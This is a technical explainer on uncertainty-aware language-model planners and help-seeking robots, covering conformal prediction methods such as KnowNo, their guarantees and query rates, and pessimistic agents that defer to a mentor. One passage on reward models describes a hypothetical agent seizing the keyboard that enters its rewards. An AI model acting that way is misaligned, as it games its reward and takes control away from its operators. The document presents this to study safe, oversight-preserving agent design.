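The proof does not require a good language model. A poor model gives low probabilities to correct options, which lowers the threshold, so more options stay in the set and the robot asks more often. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that coverage would hold even if the scores were random noise. The sets would then be random but large enough to contain the right answer as often as the designer requires. With five options and a target of 85%, they would contain about 4.25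 options on average, and the robot would almost always ask.

### From coverage to finished tasks

Coverage describes sets of options, and KnowNo needs a person's help to turn it into a success rate. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If it contains the right option and others, the person picks the right one. If the right option is missing, the robot either takes a wrong action alone or stops because the person rejects every option. Only the third case counts as a failure, and its probability is at most ε. This limit applies to all tasks together, so the error rate among unassisted actions can be higher than ε.

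The equal-ranks step assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration cases. If the designer calibrates the robot in a tidy kitchen and then moves it to a cluttered one, the right option will tend to get lower probabilities. Its score will then land in the top ranks more often than 3 times in 20, and coverage will fall below 85%. People also have to mark the calibration cases correctly, because otherwise the scores describe the wrong options.

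The same step requires the designer to fix the language model and prompts before calibrating. A new version of the model produces different scores, so the old cut-off no longer applies. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the coverage guarantee also no longer holds if the designer compares two models on the calibration cases, picks the better one, and then uses the same cases to set its cut-off. The chosen model may have done unusually well on those cases.

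Errors in perception or execution can still make the robot fail at a task. The language model works from a text description, so if the camera software leaves out the metal bowl, the options may not fit the real kitchen. The robot may also choose correctly and then drop the bowl. Ren and colleagues assume that neither error occurs, although in their tests with a mobile robot the controller carried out only about 86% of actions successfully. They suggest including these errors in the calibration in future work.

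The person's honesty and accuracy matter only when the set contains several options, because the robot then does whatever the person picks. A mistaken answer can make a task fail even though the right option was in the set.

### One calibration set for many tasks

The 85% in the proof is an average over both which task comes next and which calibration cases the designer happened to collect. In practice, a designer calibrates a robot once and then uses it for thousands of tasks. If the calibration cases happened to be easy, the cut-off is too strict and the robot will fall short of 85% across all those tasks.

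The true coverage of a robot with one fixed calibration set follows a known probability distribution. For the 17th of 19 scores, this is the beta distribution with parameters 17 and 3, which has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. There is an 11% chance that the true coverage is below 75%. More calibration cases narrow the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000, which usually gives a true coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

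KnowNo calibrates to a stricter failure rate than the user requests because an unrepresentative set of collected cases could lead to coverage below the target. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and accept a 1% chance (δ) of this happening. For a target of 85%, the basic formula would use the 341st smallest score. To meet the target with 99% confidence, the robot has to use the 357th, which raises its average coverage to about 89% but makes it ask more questions. Marking the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

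This version also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the guarantee for a fixed calibration set requires independent cases from the same source. Suppose a designer shuffles 20 task cards, calibrates on the first 19, and tests the robot on the last. All orderings are equally likely, so average coverage is still 85%. But the first 19 cards determine the last one, so once they are known, the robot's coverage on the last card is either 0% or 100%.

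### Tasks with several steps

The proof above doesn't apply to the separate steps of a task that takes several decisions. Each situation depends on what the robot did before, so the steps are not exchangeable. Even with 85% coverage at each step, a three-step task could succeed as rarely as 55% of the time, because the steps' failure rates can add up. A designer could demand 95% coverage at every step, which limits the total failure rate to 15%, but this is too cautious when errors at different steps occur in the same few tasks.

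Ren and colleagues instead treat a whole task as one calibration case. For each task, they record the correct action at every step and the probability the model gave it, assuming the robot had acted correctly until then. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest of these probabilities. If the correct actions in a three-step task got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, the score is 0.75. The designer then calculates the cut-off from these scores with the same formula as before.

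The cut-off applies to a complete sequence of actions, but the robot sees only the present step. Scoring each sequence by its lowest probability solves this problem, because the lowest probability is at least 0.2 exactly when every probability in the sequence is at least 0.2. The robot can therefore apply the same threshold at each step, without knowing what comes later, and keep exactly the sequences it would have kept if it had seen the whole task in advance.

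The guarantee for the whole task then follows step by step. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the correct action is in the set at every step of the correct sequence. If so, at the first step the robot either takes the correct action because it is the only one in the set, or asks the person, who supplies it. The robot then reaches the second step in the situation that the correct sequence would have produced, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. If the correct action is missing at some step, the robot may end up in situations unlike anything in the calibration data, but that task is already counted as a failure in the proof.

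The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings. If the robot is calibrated on whole tasks, the steps within a task need not be exchangeable, but new tasks must still come from the same source as the calibration tasks. A person who gives harder instructions once the robot has proved reliable would break this condition.

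The worst step of a task often gets a much lower probability than a typical step, so the threshold tends to be lower than for single decisions. The robot then keeps more options at every step, including the easy ones. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports that the robot can ask for help too often to be practical when the user demands a high success rate, and it trains the language model to produce smaller sets of options.

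### When several actions are acceptable

So far each step has had one correct option, but a calibration case has two if someone asks for a soda and would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite. Ren and colleagues then score the case by the acceptable option with the highest model probability. If the model gives the Coke 0.5 and the Sprite 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it shows that the set contains the acceptable option with the highest model probability with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

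This lets the robot act without settling choices that don't matter. In one test, a person asked for a drink, and the Red Bull, Pepsi and bottle of tea on the counter were all acceptable. KnowNo kept only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking.

The robot can still ask when it doesn't need to. If the model gives the Coke 0.45 and the Sprite 0.40, both pass the threshold of 0.2 and the robot asks which one to bring. The probabilities alone don't show whether both drinks are fine or one would be a mistake. An agent with candidate objectives can tell these cases apart, because it can check whether one action is among the best under every candidate.

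*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) makes the opposite choice in a system where a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checks a robot's possible actions. Its score penalizes leaving out any suitable option, so the robot tends to ask about all the plausible choices instead of guessing an unstated preference. This is useful when a person who says "a soda" has a favourite, but it adds questions when they don't mind which one they get.

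When a task has several steps and several acceptable actions, the correct sequences form a branching tree. For example, a robot that has to pick up three blocks can do so in any order. Ren and colleagues calibrate on a single branch, choosing the most probable acceptable action at each step. When the robot asks for help, the person therefore has to choose the highest-ranked acceptable option, and the robot lists the options from most to least probable to make this easier. If the person picks another block that would do just as well, the task may still succeed, but the proof no longer covers the robot's actions.

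### Success on average, but not in every kind of situation

Suppose 90% of a robot's instructions are routine and 10% involve something dangerous. A planner whose set always contains the right option for routine instructions and never contains it for dangerous ones has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates use an example with the same proportions to show that average coverage can be high even when one group has none. They also note that the score KnowNo uses tends to give too little coverage in hard groups and more than necessary in easy ones.

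A designer who can sort instructions into a few groups in advance can calibrate each group separately. The proof then applies within each group, but each group needs its own calibration cases. A 99% target for dangerous instructions would require at least 99 dangerous cases, and the robot would have to recognize an instruction as dangerous before choosing its threshold.

Dividing the groups more finely doesn't lead to a guarantee for every individual situation. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a proof that such a guarantee is impossible in general when situations vary continuously, so the exact same situation is unlikely to occur twice. A method that guaranteed 85% coverage in each such situation, for any distribution of tasks, would have to include every option at least 85% of the time, even absurd ones. The calibration data almost certainly don't include the exact situation the robot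 faces, so they can't rule out that an absurd option is right there. Stronger guarantees need assumptions about how similar situations relate to each other.

The success rate also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a soda in the wrong drawer or starts a fire in the microwave. A designer can lower ε to make fires less likely, but with a single threshold for all instructions, the robot will also ask more often about drawers.

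### Smaller sets are not the same as fewer questions

Ren and colleagues try to minimise human help, which they measure by the average number of options in the set. KnowNo's rule maintains coverage with any model, but it is guaranteed to give the smallest average set among methods with the same coverage only if the model's probabilities are accurate. One of the models they tested, GPT-3.5, favoured the letters D and E over A and B, and the robot still reached its target success rate but had to ask more often.

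Even with accurate probabilities, the method with the smallest average set size doesn't always interrupt people the least. Suppose one method gives two options on each of ten tasks. Its average set size is 2, and the robot asks ten times. Another method gives one option on seven tasks and all five options on the other three. Its average is 2.2, but the robot asks only three times. If both methods have the same coverage, a busy person would prefer the second, although each of its questions takes longer to answer.

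Ren and colleagues left this problem for future work. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, address it with a score that penalizes having more than one option and adds a smaller penalty for each option in the set. They tested it on four-choice exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a coverage target of 95%. KnowNo's score left more than one option on 67.5% of the questions, with 2.43 options on average. The new score reduced that share to 58.7%, while the average size rose only to 2.48.

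Removing the size penalty altogether cut the share to 54.4%. The method then keeps either only the model's top choice or every option on the list. None of these tests involved robots, but a robot using this version would interrupt less often, and whenever it did ask, it would not have narrowed down the options.

### Plausible actions and plausible objectives

A set may contain only one action because every plausible objective leads to it, as with opening the microwave door, or because the language model has given the other objectives little weight. In another of Ren and colleagues' tests, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer. The scene had a Coke, a Sprite and two closed drawers, so there were four possible goals, each requiring a different action. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask for help.

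The person wanted this, but the instruction didn't say so. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards the top drawer. An agent that kept all four goals as candidates would have found that they disagreed, and would have asked. KnowNo's guarantee allows such guesses as long as the robot succeeds often enough over all its tasks.

A set of candidate objectives also contains information about how bad a mistake would be. In the office example, the robot could use it to work out that shredding the wrong papers would be far worse than filing them needlessly. KnowNo has only a probability for each action. If the model gives 0.75 to one option and 0.15 to another, the robot takes the more probable one, whether a mistake would put something in the wrong drawer or damage a microwave.

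When the candidates are objectives, each answer can permanently rule some out, so the simplest algorithm asks only a limited number of questions. In KnowNo, the person's choice settles the current step and becomes part of the context for the rest of the task, but it doesn't change the threshold or the language model. If new tasks keep coming from the same source, the robot is as likely to need help on the thousandth task as on the first, and the total number of questions grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

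## How often language-model planners succeed and how often they ask

Conformal planners have mostly come close to their target success rates in tests, but KnowNo, the first of them, asked for help at more than half of its decisions. Ren and colleagues tested it on physical robots. In one setting, a robot arm sorted three toy foods per trial, putting those a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the rest on a green plate. The person had opinions about 28 foods, and the prompt revealed only ten of them. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions that ranged from clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", to ambiguous and dangerous.

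"Robots That Ask For Help: Uncertainty Alignment for Large Language Model Planners" compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with an uncalibrated method, which adds options in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability under the model reaches a chosen total.

| Setting and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
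| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated | none | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's query rate is 14 percentage points lower than the uncalibrated method's in both settings. The comparison is fair because the two methods found the right plan equally often. To ensure this, Ren and colleagues first ran simulations to find the total at which the uncalibrated method failed as often as KnowNo. For sorting, that total was 58%. If they had used 75% to match KnowNo's target, the uncalibrated robot would have asked at 87% of steps. KnowNo's lead would have looked twice as large, but partly because the uncalibrated robot was being more cautious.

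The query rate per step is also lower than the share of trials in which a person has to be available. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the 50 sorting trials, and the uncalibrated method asked in all of them. KnowNo's figure is close to the 93% expected if each of three steps has an independent 58% chance of a question.

In the kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks, short of its 85% target, because the controller succeeded only about 86% of the time and the guarantee doesn't cover controller failures. Multiplying the 87% rate of correct plans by 86% gives 75%, close to the observed figure. To complete 85% of tasks with this controller, the robot would need the right plan about 99% of the time, so it would have to ask much more often. In the sorting trials, the gripper failed only once, so 38 correct plans led to 37 completed tasks.

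### How wrong the unassisted actions can be

A person who leaves the robot to work alone needs to know how often its unassisted actions are wrong. The success rate over all tasks gives only a ceiling on this. For single-step tasks, the argument is short:

1. Every wrong unassisted action is a failed task, and at most a share ε of all tasks fail.
2. The error rate among unassisted actions is the share of tasks with a wrong unassisted action, divided by the share of tasks on which the robot acts alone.
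3. That error rate is therefore at most ε divided by the share of tasks on which the robot acts alone.

In the kitchen, ε was 0.15 and the robot acted alone on 33% of tasks, so up to 45% of its unassisted actions could have been wrong without violating the guarantee. The robot would reach this upper limit only if every failure came from an unassisted action, but some failures occur because the robot asks for help and none of its options is right.

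The guaranteed maximum error rate is still too high to be reassuring. When the kitchen robot never asked for help, its plans were wrong 38% of the time, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that the robot acts alone on the tasks it understands best.

For a fixed target, the ceiling rises as the robot asks for help more often, because the same number of permitted failures could occur among fewer unassisted actions. The table applies the formula to KnowNo's other single-step tests, all with a target of 85%.

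| Test | Query rate | Acts alone | Ceiling on unassisted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table, unusual names for objects | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| Kitchen | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| Simulated table, vague directions | 69% | 31% | 48% |
| Simulated table, vague numbers | 79% | 21% | 71% |
| Kitchen, GPT-3.5 as the planner | 86% | 14% | No limit |
| Two-armed robot, all instructions ambiguous | 92% | 8% | No limit |

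In the last two rows, the permitted failures outnumber the unassisted actions, so all of those actions could be wrong. The sorting trials have the same problem at the level of whole tasks. The robot finished only four of the 50 trials without asking a question and chose a wrong plan in 12, so based on the totals alone, all four could have been failures.

Ren and colleagues report success over all tasks, not separately for unassisted actions. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) come closer to measuring success on unassisted actions with the overstep rate, the share of a planner's unassisted choices that are incorrect or overconfident. They ran KnowNo with GPT-4 on 200 kitchen instructions, without a physical robot, and counted a success whenever KnowNo's set of candidate actions contained what the person wanted. KnowNo acted alone on 28% of the tasks, and its overstep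 rate was 37.5%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it acted alone on 25.5%, and the rate was 58.8%.

The overstep rate probably overstates the error rate somewhat, because it seems to include overconfident guesses that turned out to be right. In the same GPT-4 tests, another method missed the person's intent in only 3% of tasks but overstepped in about 5%. Even so, KnowNo's overstep rates are not far below the ceiling on its error rate. It failed on 17% of tasks with either model, so the ceiling is 61% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. A planner can therefore come within 2 points of an 85% success target while half or more of what it does alone is wrong or a guess.

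### Explaining past answers to the model

Liang and colleagues' own planner keeps KnowNo's conformal step but gives the language model better information first:

1. Before the robot goes into use, a person marks the valid options for a few hundred practice tasks.
2. The language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid, and a program stores it with the instruction.
3. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar stored instructions and adds their explanations to the prompt.
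4. The model proposes options, reasons about which ones are safe and fit the instruction, and then gives the probabilities for the conformal step.

With this help, the model tends to give the right option a higher probability on the calibration tasks, so the threshold rises and fewer wrong options pass it. For the guarantee to hold, the practice tasks must be separate from the calibration tasks. Otherwise the program could retrieve the explanation written for the task it is being scored on, which would make the calibration tasks look easier than new ones.

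Liang and colleagues also tested a direct version, which uses the model's own list of valid options instead of a conformal threshold. The table shows the results with GPT-4 on the 200 kitchen instructions.

| Method | Success | Query rate | Clear tasks with a question | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83.0% | 72.0% | 47.6% | 37.5% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 83.0% | 60.5% | 3.2% | 25.3% |
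| Introspective planning, direct | 99.5% | 68.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

In the first two rows, the success rate is the same, but the new planner's query rate is 11.5 points lower than KnowNo's. The drop came from clear instructions. The reported percentages imply that 63 of the 200 tasks were clear and 137 were ambiguous. KnowNo asked for help on about 30 of the clear tasks, and the new planner on about 2. On the ambiguous tasks, where questions are useful, the new planner asked slightly more often, on about 119 tasks compared with about 114 for KnowNo.

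By these counts, a planner that asked about every ambiguous task and no clear one would have a query rate of 68.5% on this test. A planner that asks less often is guessing on some ambiguous instructions, so the lowest query rate isn't the best one.

The direct version has exactly that query rate, although it still asked about two clear tasks. It had a higher success rate and a lower query rate than KnowNo, so the comparison doesn't depend on holding either rate fixed. But it offers no guarantee, and users can't set its success rate in advance. On 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, its success rate fell to 92.0%, still above KnowNo's 85.0%, but it asked more often, with a query rate of 65.0% compared with 61.0%.

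A second set of 200 instructions put more weight on safety, with tasks such as choosing a tray for the oven. The conformal version succeeded on 87.5% of these with a query rate of 63.0%, while KnowNo succeeded on 84.5% with a query rate of 77.5%. However, the conformal version chose an unsafe action without asking in 1.5% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for KnowNo, a difference of one task.

The options a robot offers can also be dangerous. On a test with only safety-critical instructions, 64% of KnowNo's option sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for the direct version. KnowNo's success rate on that test was 83.0%, assuming the person never picks the unsafe option.

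### Training the model to leave fewer options

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model instead of changing its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for giving the correct action a high probability. They add a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains both the correct action and a wrong one. The penalty is the amount by which the most probable wrong action's probability exceeds the threshold.

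Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct action and 0.3 to its closest rival. The penalty is 0.1, and it disappears once the rival drops to 0.2, because the robot would then be about to act without asking for help. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.05, there is almost no penalty, and the model first has to learn which action is right. The threshold depends on the model, so the program recalculates it at intervals during training. The designer then needs tasks not used in training to set the final threshold.

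An earlier method for image classifiers penalized large sets from the start and had no separate term for accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied this method to their language model, the model learned nothing and the robot kept asking for help at every step. The untrained model was confident and wrong, so small changes to its weights barely affected the penalty, and the penalty could not guide training.

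They tested their method in a simulated grid world with six possible actions and 400 test missions, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Success means that the robot produced a correct plan with whatever help it requested. The last row comes from 80 missions in a different grid with new objects, for which they did not recalibrate.

| Target | Success, ordinary fine-tuning | Success, CoFineLLM | Query rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Query rate, CoFineLLM |
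|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 95%, new setting | 95.1% | 98.1% | 11.7% | 6.0% |

Success rates are exactly equal only in the 95% row of the original setting. In the other rows, CoFineLLM succeeded slightly more often while asking less, so it didn't reduce its questions by making more mistakes. In the original setting, the penalty lowered the query rate by about 3 points at targets from 85% to 95%, but only about 1 point at 96%.

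Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the small language model (Gemma3-1B) asked at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the query rate to 12.7%, and the new penalty reduced it by another 3 percentage points.

CoFineLLM's results give a much more useful upper bound on unassisted error than KnowNo's kitchen results. At a target of 95%, CoFineLLM finished 49.8% of missions without asking a question and failed on 1.3% of all missions. Even if every failure had occurred in a mission without questions, only 2.6% of those missions would have failed.

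However, missions like the one with the yellow ball specify exactly what the person wants. The robot asks because its model is bad at finding the way, which more training can fix. Training can't reveal which of two identical drawers a person means, so these query rates don't show how often a well-trained robot would need to ask in a kitchen with ambiguous instructions.

### When the robot can't carry out any option

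KnowNo's kitchen robot often chose the right action and then failed to perform it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* addresses this by having the robot choose among movements by their predicted results, instead of choosing among sentences. A trained control policy proposes ten movements, a learned world model predicts each one's result, and a vision-language model describes those results. A second model then judges which description fits the instruction, or selects "none of the above".

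As in KnowNo, the robot acts if the conformal set contains a single movement and asks a question if it contains several. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot can't do what the person wants, so asking what they want won't help. The robot asks the person to guide it by remote control instead, and uses the demonstration to train a correction to its policy.

The probabilities come from a method that reintroduces candidate objectives. Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the options will pick that hole. The method first prompts the model to list the possible intentions with a probability for each, then to rate every option under each intention. None of the ten movements suits a left-handed person, so if the person might be left-handed, "none of the above"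 gets a substantial probability and the robot doesn't act on the guess.

In tests with 40 instructions per task, this method met the 85% coverage target with fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before rating the options worked badly. The model treated almost everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question nearly every time.

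The paper also measures how much of each task a person spends intervening, and compares this with the results for two older methods. In one, a person watches and takes over at will. In the other, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree about the movement.

| Task | New method | Person decides | Policy copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
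| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Each figure is the number of steps under human control divided by the length of the task, with a spoken question counted as one step, so it isn't a query rate. The figures also don't compare the methods at the same success rate. But when the researchers compared the robots after training, they gave all three methods the same number of demonstrations, and the new method led to the highest success rate.

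The method based on disagreement did worst because different movements can have equally good results. Two policies may grip a cup at different points and both deliver it safely. A robot that compares movements will ask for help choosing between them, which it could avoid by comparing the results instead.

Clarifying questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with a version that never asked. Training on demonstrations added another 15 points on both physical tasks. With 20 ambiguous trials per task, each gain is three trials.

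### Asking only when many options remain

A robot can sometimes act without asking even when its set contains more than one action. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested this looser rule with a simulated agent that follows written directions through scanned buildings. If the number of moves in its set exceeded a limit, the agent asked for help and the simulator told it the correct move. Otherwise, it took its preferred move.

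Without help, the agent completed 71.2% of routes. When it asked only if more than 15 moves remained, it completed 76.9%, with a query rate of 6.4%. Lowering the threshold to eight moves raised success to 91.1% and the query rate to 32.3%, and lowering it to one move raised them to 98.8% and 68.7%.

The first questions improved success the most per question. Raising the query rate from zero to 6.4% increased success by 5.7 points, or 0.9 points for each point of query rate. The final increase in query rate, from 32.3% to 68.7%, added only 0.2 points of success for each point. A designer who accepts 91% success can avoid more than half the questions.

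But the reasoning behind the guarantee no longer holds under the looser rule. With a limit of 15, the agent may pick one move while 14 others are still plausible, so it can choose wrongly even when the right move is in the set. The researchers also tested the limits on the same routes they used to measure success, and their simulated helper never made a mistake. A designer would have to choose the limit using separate routes, and the same limit leads to different query rates with different navigation models.

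Like KnowNo, this method calibrates on each route's worst step, but it also admits more moves when the model is less confident. A simpler method, used for comparison, treats every step as a separate case. When both aimed for 90% coverage in new buildings, the simpler method fell short for all four navigation models on one set of routes, while the new method met the target for all four.

It did so largely by keeping more moves. With one model, the new method covered 88.8% of steps with an average of 3.1 moves in the set, while the simpler method covered 88.3% with 2.4. These figures come from different targets, but they show that the new method doesn't keep fewer moves at equal coverage. It also missed its target for whole routes in new buildings in five of six combinations of model and dataset, because the calibration routes came from other buildings.

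### Comparing sampled programs

Coding assistants can find disagreements without probabilities, because they can run several candidate programs and compare the results. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. The system generates test inputs, has a language model write several programs for the same request, and runs each program on the inputs. If the outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous and asks the user about it. If they match, it returns a program without asking.

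Suppose someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given the list 3, 1, 3, one program returns 3, 1 and another sorts the result and returns 1, 3. The system should then ask whether the order matters. It doesn't ask when two programs look different but always produce the same output, just as it doesn't ask when two objectives lead to the same action.

In a trial with ten participants, the system raised the share of problems that GPT-4 solved from 71% to 81% on one set of short programming tasks. The baseline was GPT-4 writing programs without asking, so the result shows that the answers helped, but not that comparing outputs picks better moments to ask than another rule would at the same query rate.

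*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this kind of agreement predicts correctness. The system translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the door within ten seconds", which a robot's planner can carry out. It samples five translations and checks by program whether they are logically equivalent. With GPT-5.2 as the translator, 77.8% of the translations were wrong when the samples disagreed, and 37.5% were wrong when they all agreed. Disagreement is a good reason to ask, but agreement on this task was too unreliable to justify acting without asking.

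They therefore added a second check, in which one language model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. This can catch errors the translator makes every time, such as attaching a time limit to the wrong part of a sentence. The combined score separated correct from incorrect translations better than either check alone.

The system accepts or withholds each translation and never asks a question. When it withholds one, someone has to rephrase the instruction or write the formula by hand, so the share of withheld translations serves as the query rate. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all instructions lead to a translation that is both accepted and wrong. This directly limits the quantity in the first step of the ceiling argument.

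About 48% of GPT-5.2's translations were wrong before any selection. With a 10% limit on the share of all translations that were both accepted and wrong, the system accepted 34.7% of them, so up to 29% of the accepted translations could still be wrong on average (0.10/0.347). For a translator trained for a different formal language, with an error rate of about 15%, the system accepted 88.9%, of which up to 11% could be wrong on average. When agreement between samples was the only check, the system accepted none of GPT-5.2's translations, because too many wrong ones had perfect agreement for any threshold to meet the limit.

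Calibrating for coverage instead doesn't control these errors. When Wang and colleagues applied a standard coverage threshold to the same scores, the rate of accepted wrong translations exceeded the chosen limit in 13 of 18 tests with GPT-5.2 on one formal language. In the worst case, with a limit of 5%, the system accepted a wrong translation for 48.5% of all instructions. KnowNo can rely on coverage because it asks for help when a wrong option passes the threshold alongside the right one. A system that scores only one translation has no other option to compare it with, so a wrong translation that passes the threshold goes straight to the planner.

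## Pessimistic agents that hand the choice to a mentor

A conformal planner's guarantee covers only tasks that resemble its calibration cases, and it allows a fixed share of them to fail. It offers little protection against a new disaster that must not happen even once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this problem with an agent that judges each plan by its worst result across a candidate set and can hand the choice of action to a mentor. The agent's designers don't have to describe the disasters in advance.

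The candidates are *world-models*, which give probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far and the action the agent takes. Two world-models can agree about every physical effect of an action but disagree about whether it earns a reward, so the candidate set covers uncertainty about the objective as well as the facts. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that situations repeat or that the agent can undo its mistakes.

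An agent in an unknown world has to explore, and without those assumptions exploring can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to become nearly optimal in any computable environment. Such an agent must eventually try every sequence of actions, including any that would destroy it. The pessimistic agent avoids unfamiliar actions and leaves the exploring to the mentor.

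### How the agent decides

Before each action, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by *posterior* probability, meaning their probability after it has taken all the evidence so far into account.
2. It takes models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds a share β, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. These models form the candidate set for this step.
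3. It calculates the value of each policy under each of these models. The value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's lowest value is its *pessimistic value*.
4. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value, which is the maximin rule.
5. It draws one world-model at random from the posterior. It also draws one model of the mentor's policy, using separate probabilities that it updates whenever the mentor acts. It then calculates the value of following that mentor-model in that world.
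6. It asks the mentor if this sampled value is higher than the best pessimistic value plus a random positive number, or if the best pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Suppose the agent has four world-models and is choosing between a familiar plan and a novel one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
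| Value of the familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Value of the novel plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the set contains only models 1 and 2, because their combined probability is 0.9. Under both models, the novel plan is worth at least 0.8 and the familiar plan at least 0.5, so the agent prefers the novel plan. With β = 0.95, the set also includes model 3. The novel plan's pessimistic value drops to 0 and the familiar plan's to 0.4, so the agent prefers the familiar plan.

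Suppose the mentor's sampled value is 0.9 and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With β = 0.95, the agent asks if the number is below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.25. With β = 0.85, it asks if the number is below 0.1, which has a probability of 0.05. With β = 0.99, the set includes model 4, both plans have a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent always asks.

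At β = 0.95, the agent often acts while its candidates disagree. Models 1 and 2 favour the novel plan and model 3 favours the familiar one, so the simplest algorithm would have to ask. The pessimistic agent can act because the familiar plan is tolerable under all three models, as filing was in the office example.

Most of the agent's questions still come from disagreement among the models in its set. If those models agreed on the value of every policy, no mentor could do better under them than the agent's own policy. As long as that policy's value was above zero, the agent would ask only if it drew a world-model from outside the set.

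### When the models disagree about the reward

Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators enter its rewards at a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types, while in another it depends on how satisfied the operators are. The two models make the same predictions as long as satisfied operators type high numbers, so the agent can't learn from ordinary work which is right.

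Suppose seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.05 under the satisfaction model, while ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both. If the keyboard model has probability 0.9, seizing the keyboard is worth 0.905 on average, so an agent that maximizes average reward will do it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 includes both models and keeps working, without needing to ask. With β = 0.85, it would include only the keyboard model and seize the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter use this argument to motivate pessimism and don't claim that it is conclusive.

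### Matching the mentor with fewer questions

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, a pessimistic agent's own policy performs at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero. Both results assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers.

A world-model that keeps a lasting share of the posterior must come to predict the results of the agent's actual behavior correctly, because wrong predictions would reduce its share. If the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's own, the agent would keep asking and would see the results. All the models in its candidate set would then value the mentor's policy accurately, and the maximin rule would choose a policy at least as good. Once the mentor has no advantage, the sampled value rarely exceeds the pessimistic value by enough to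 trigger a question. A pessimistic value of zero also triggers questions, and for these to stop eventually, the designer has to keep every actual reward above some small positive amount.

An agent can keep asking questions forever even if its query probability goes to zero. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the agent would ask about 14 questions on average in the first million steps, and the expected total would grow without limit.

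The comparison with the mentor also starts from wherever the agent is now. If an early mistake permanently halves the reward anyone can earn, the mentor would do badly from that point too, so the mistake doesn't count against the agent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) identifies this weakness in earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors, and proves a guarantee that does count such mistakes, for a narrower class of environments.

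### Why the agent doesn't set precedents

The main safety theorem concerns *events*. An event is any condition that a program can check from the history and the agent's next action, within set limits on time and memory. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. For an event *E* that has not yet happened, the theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time:

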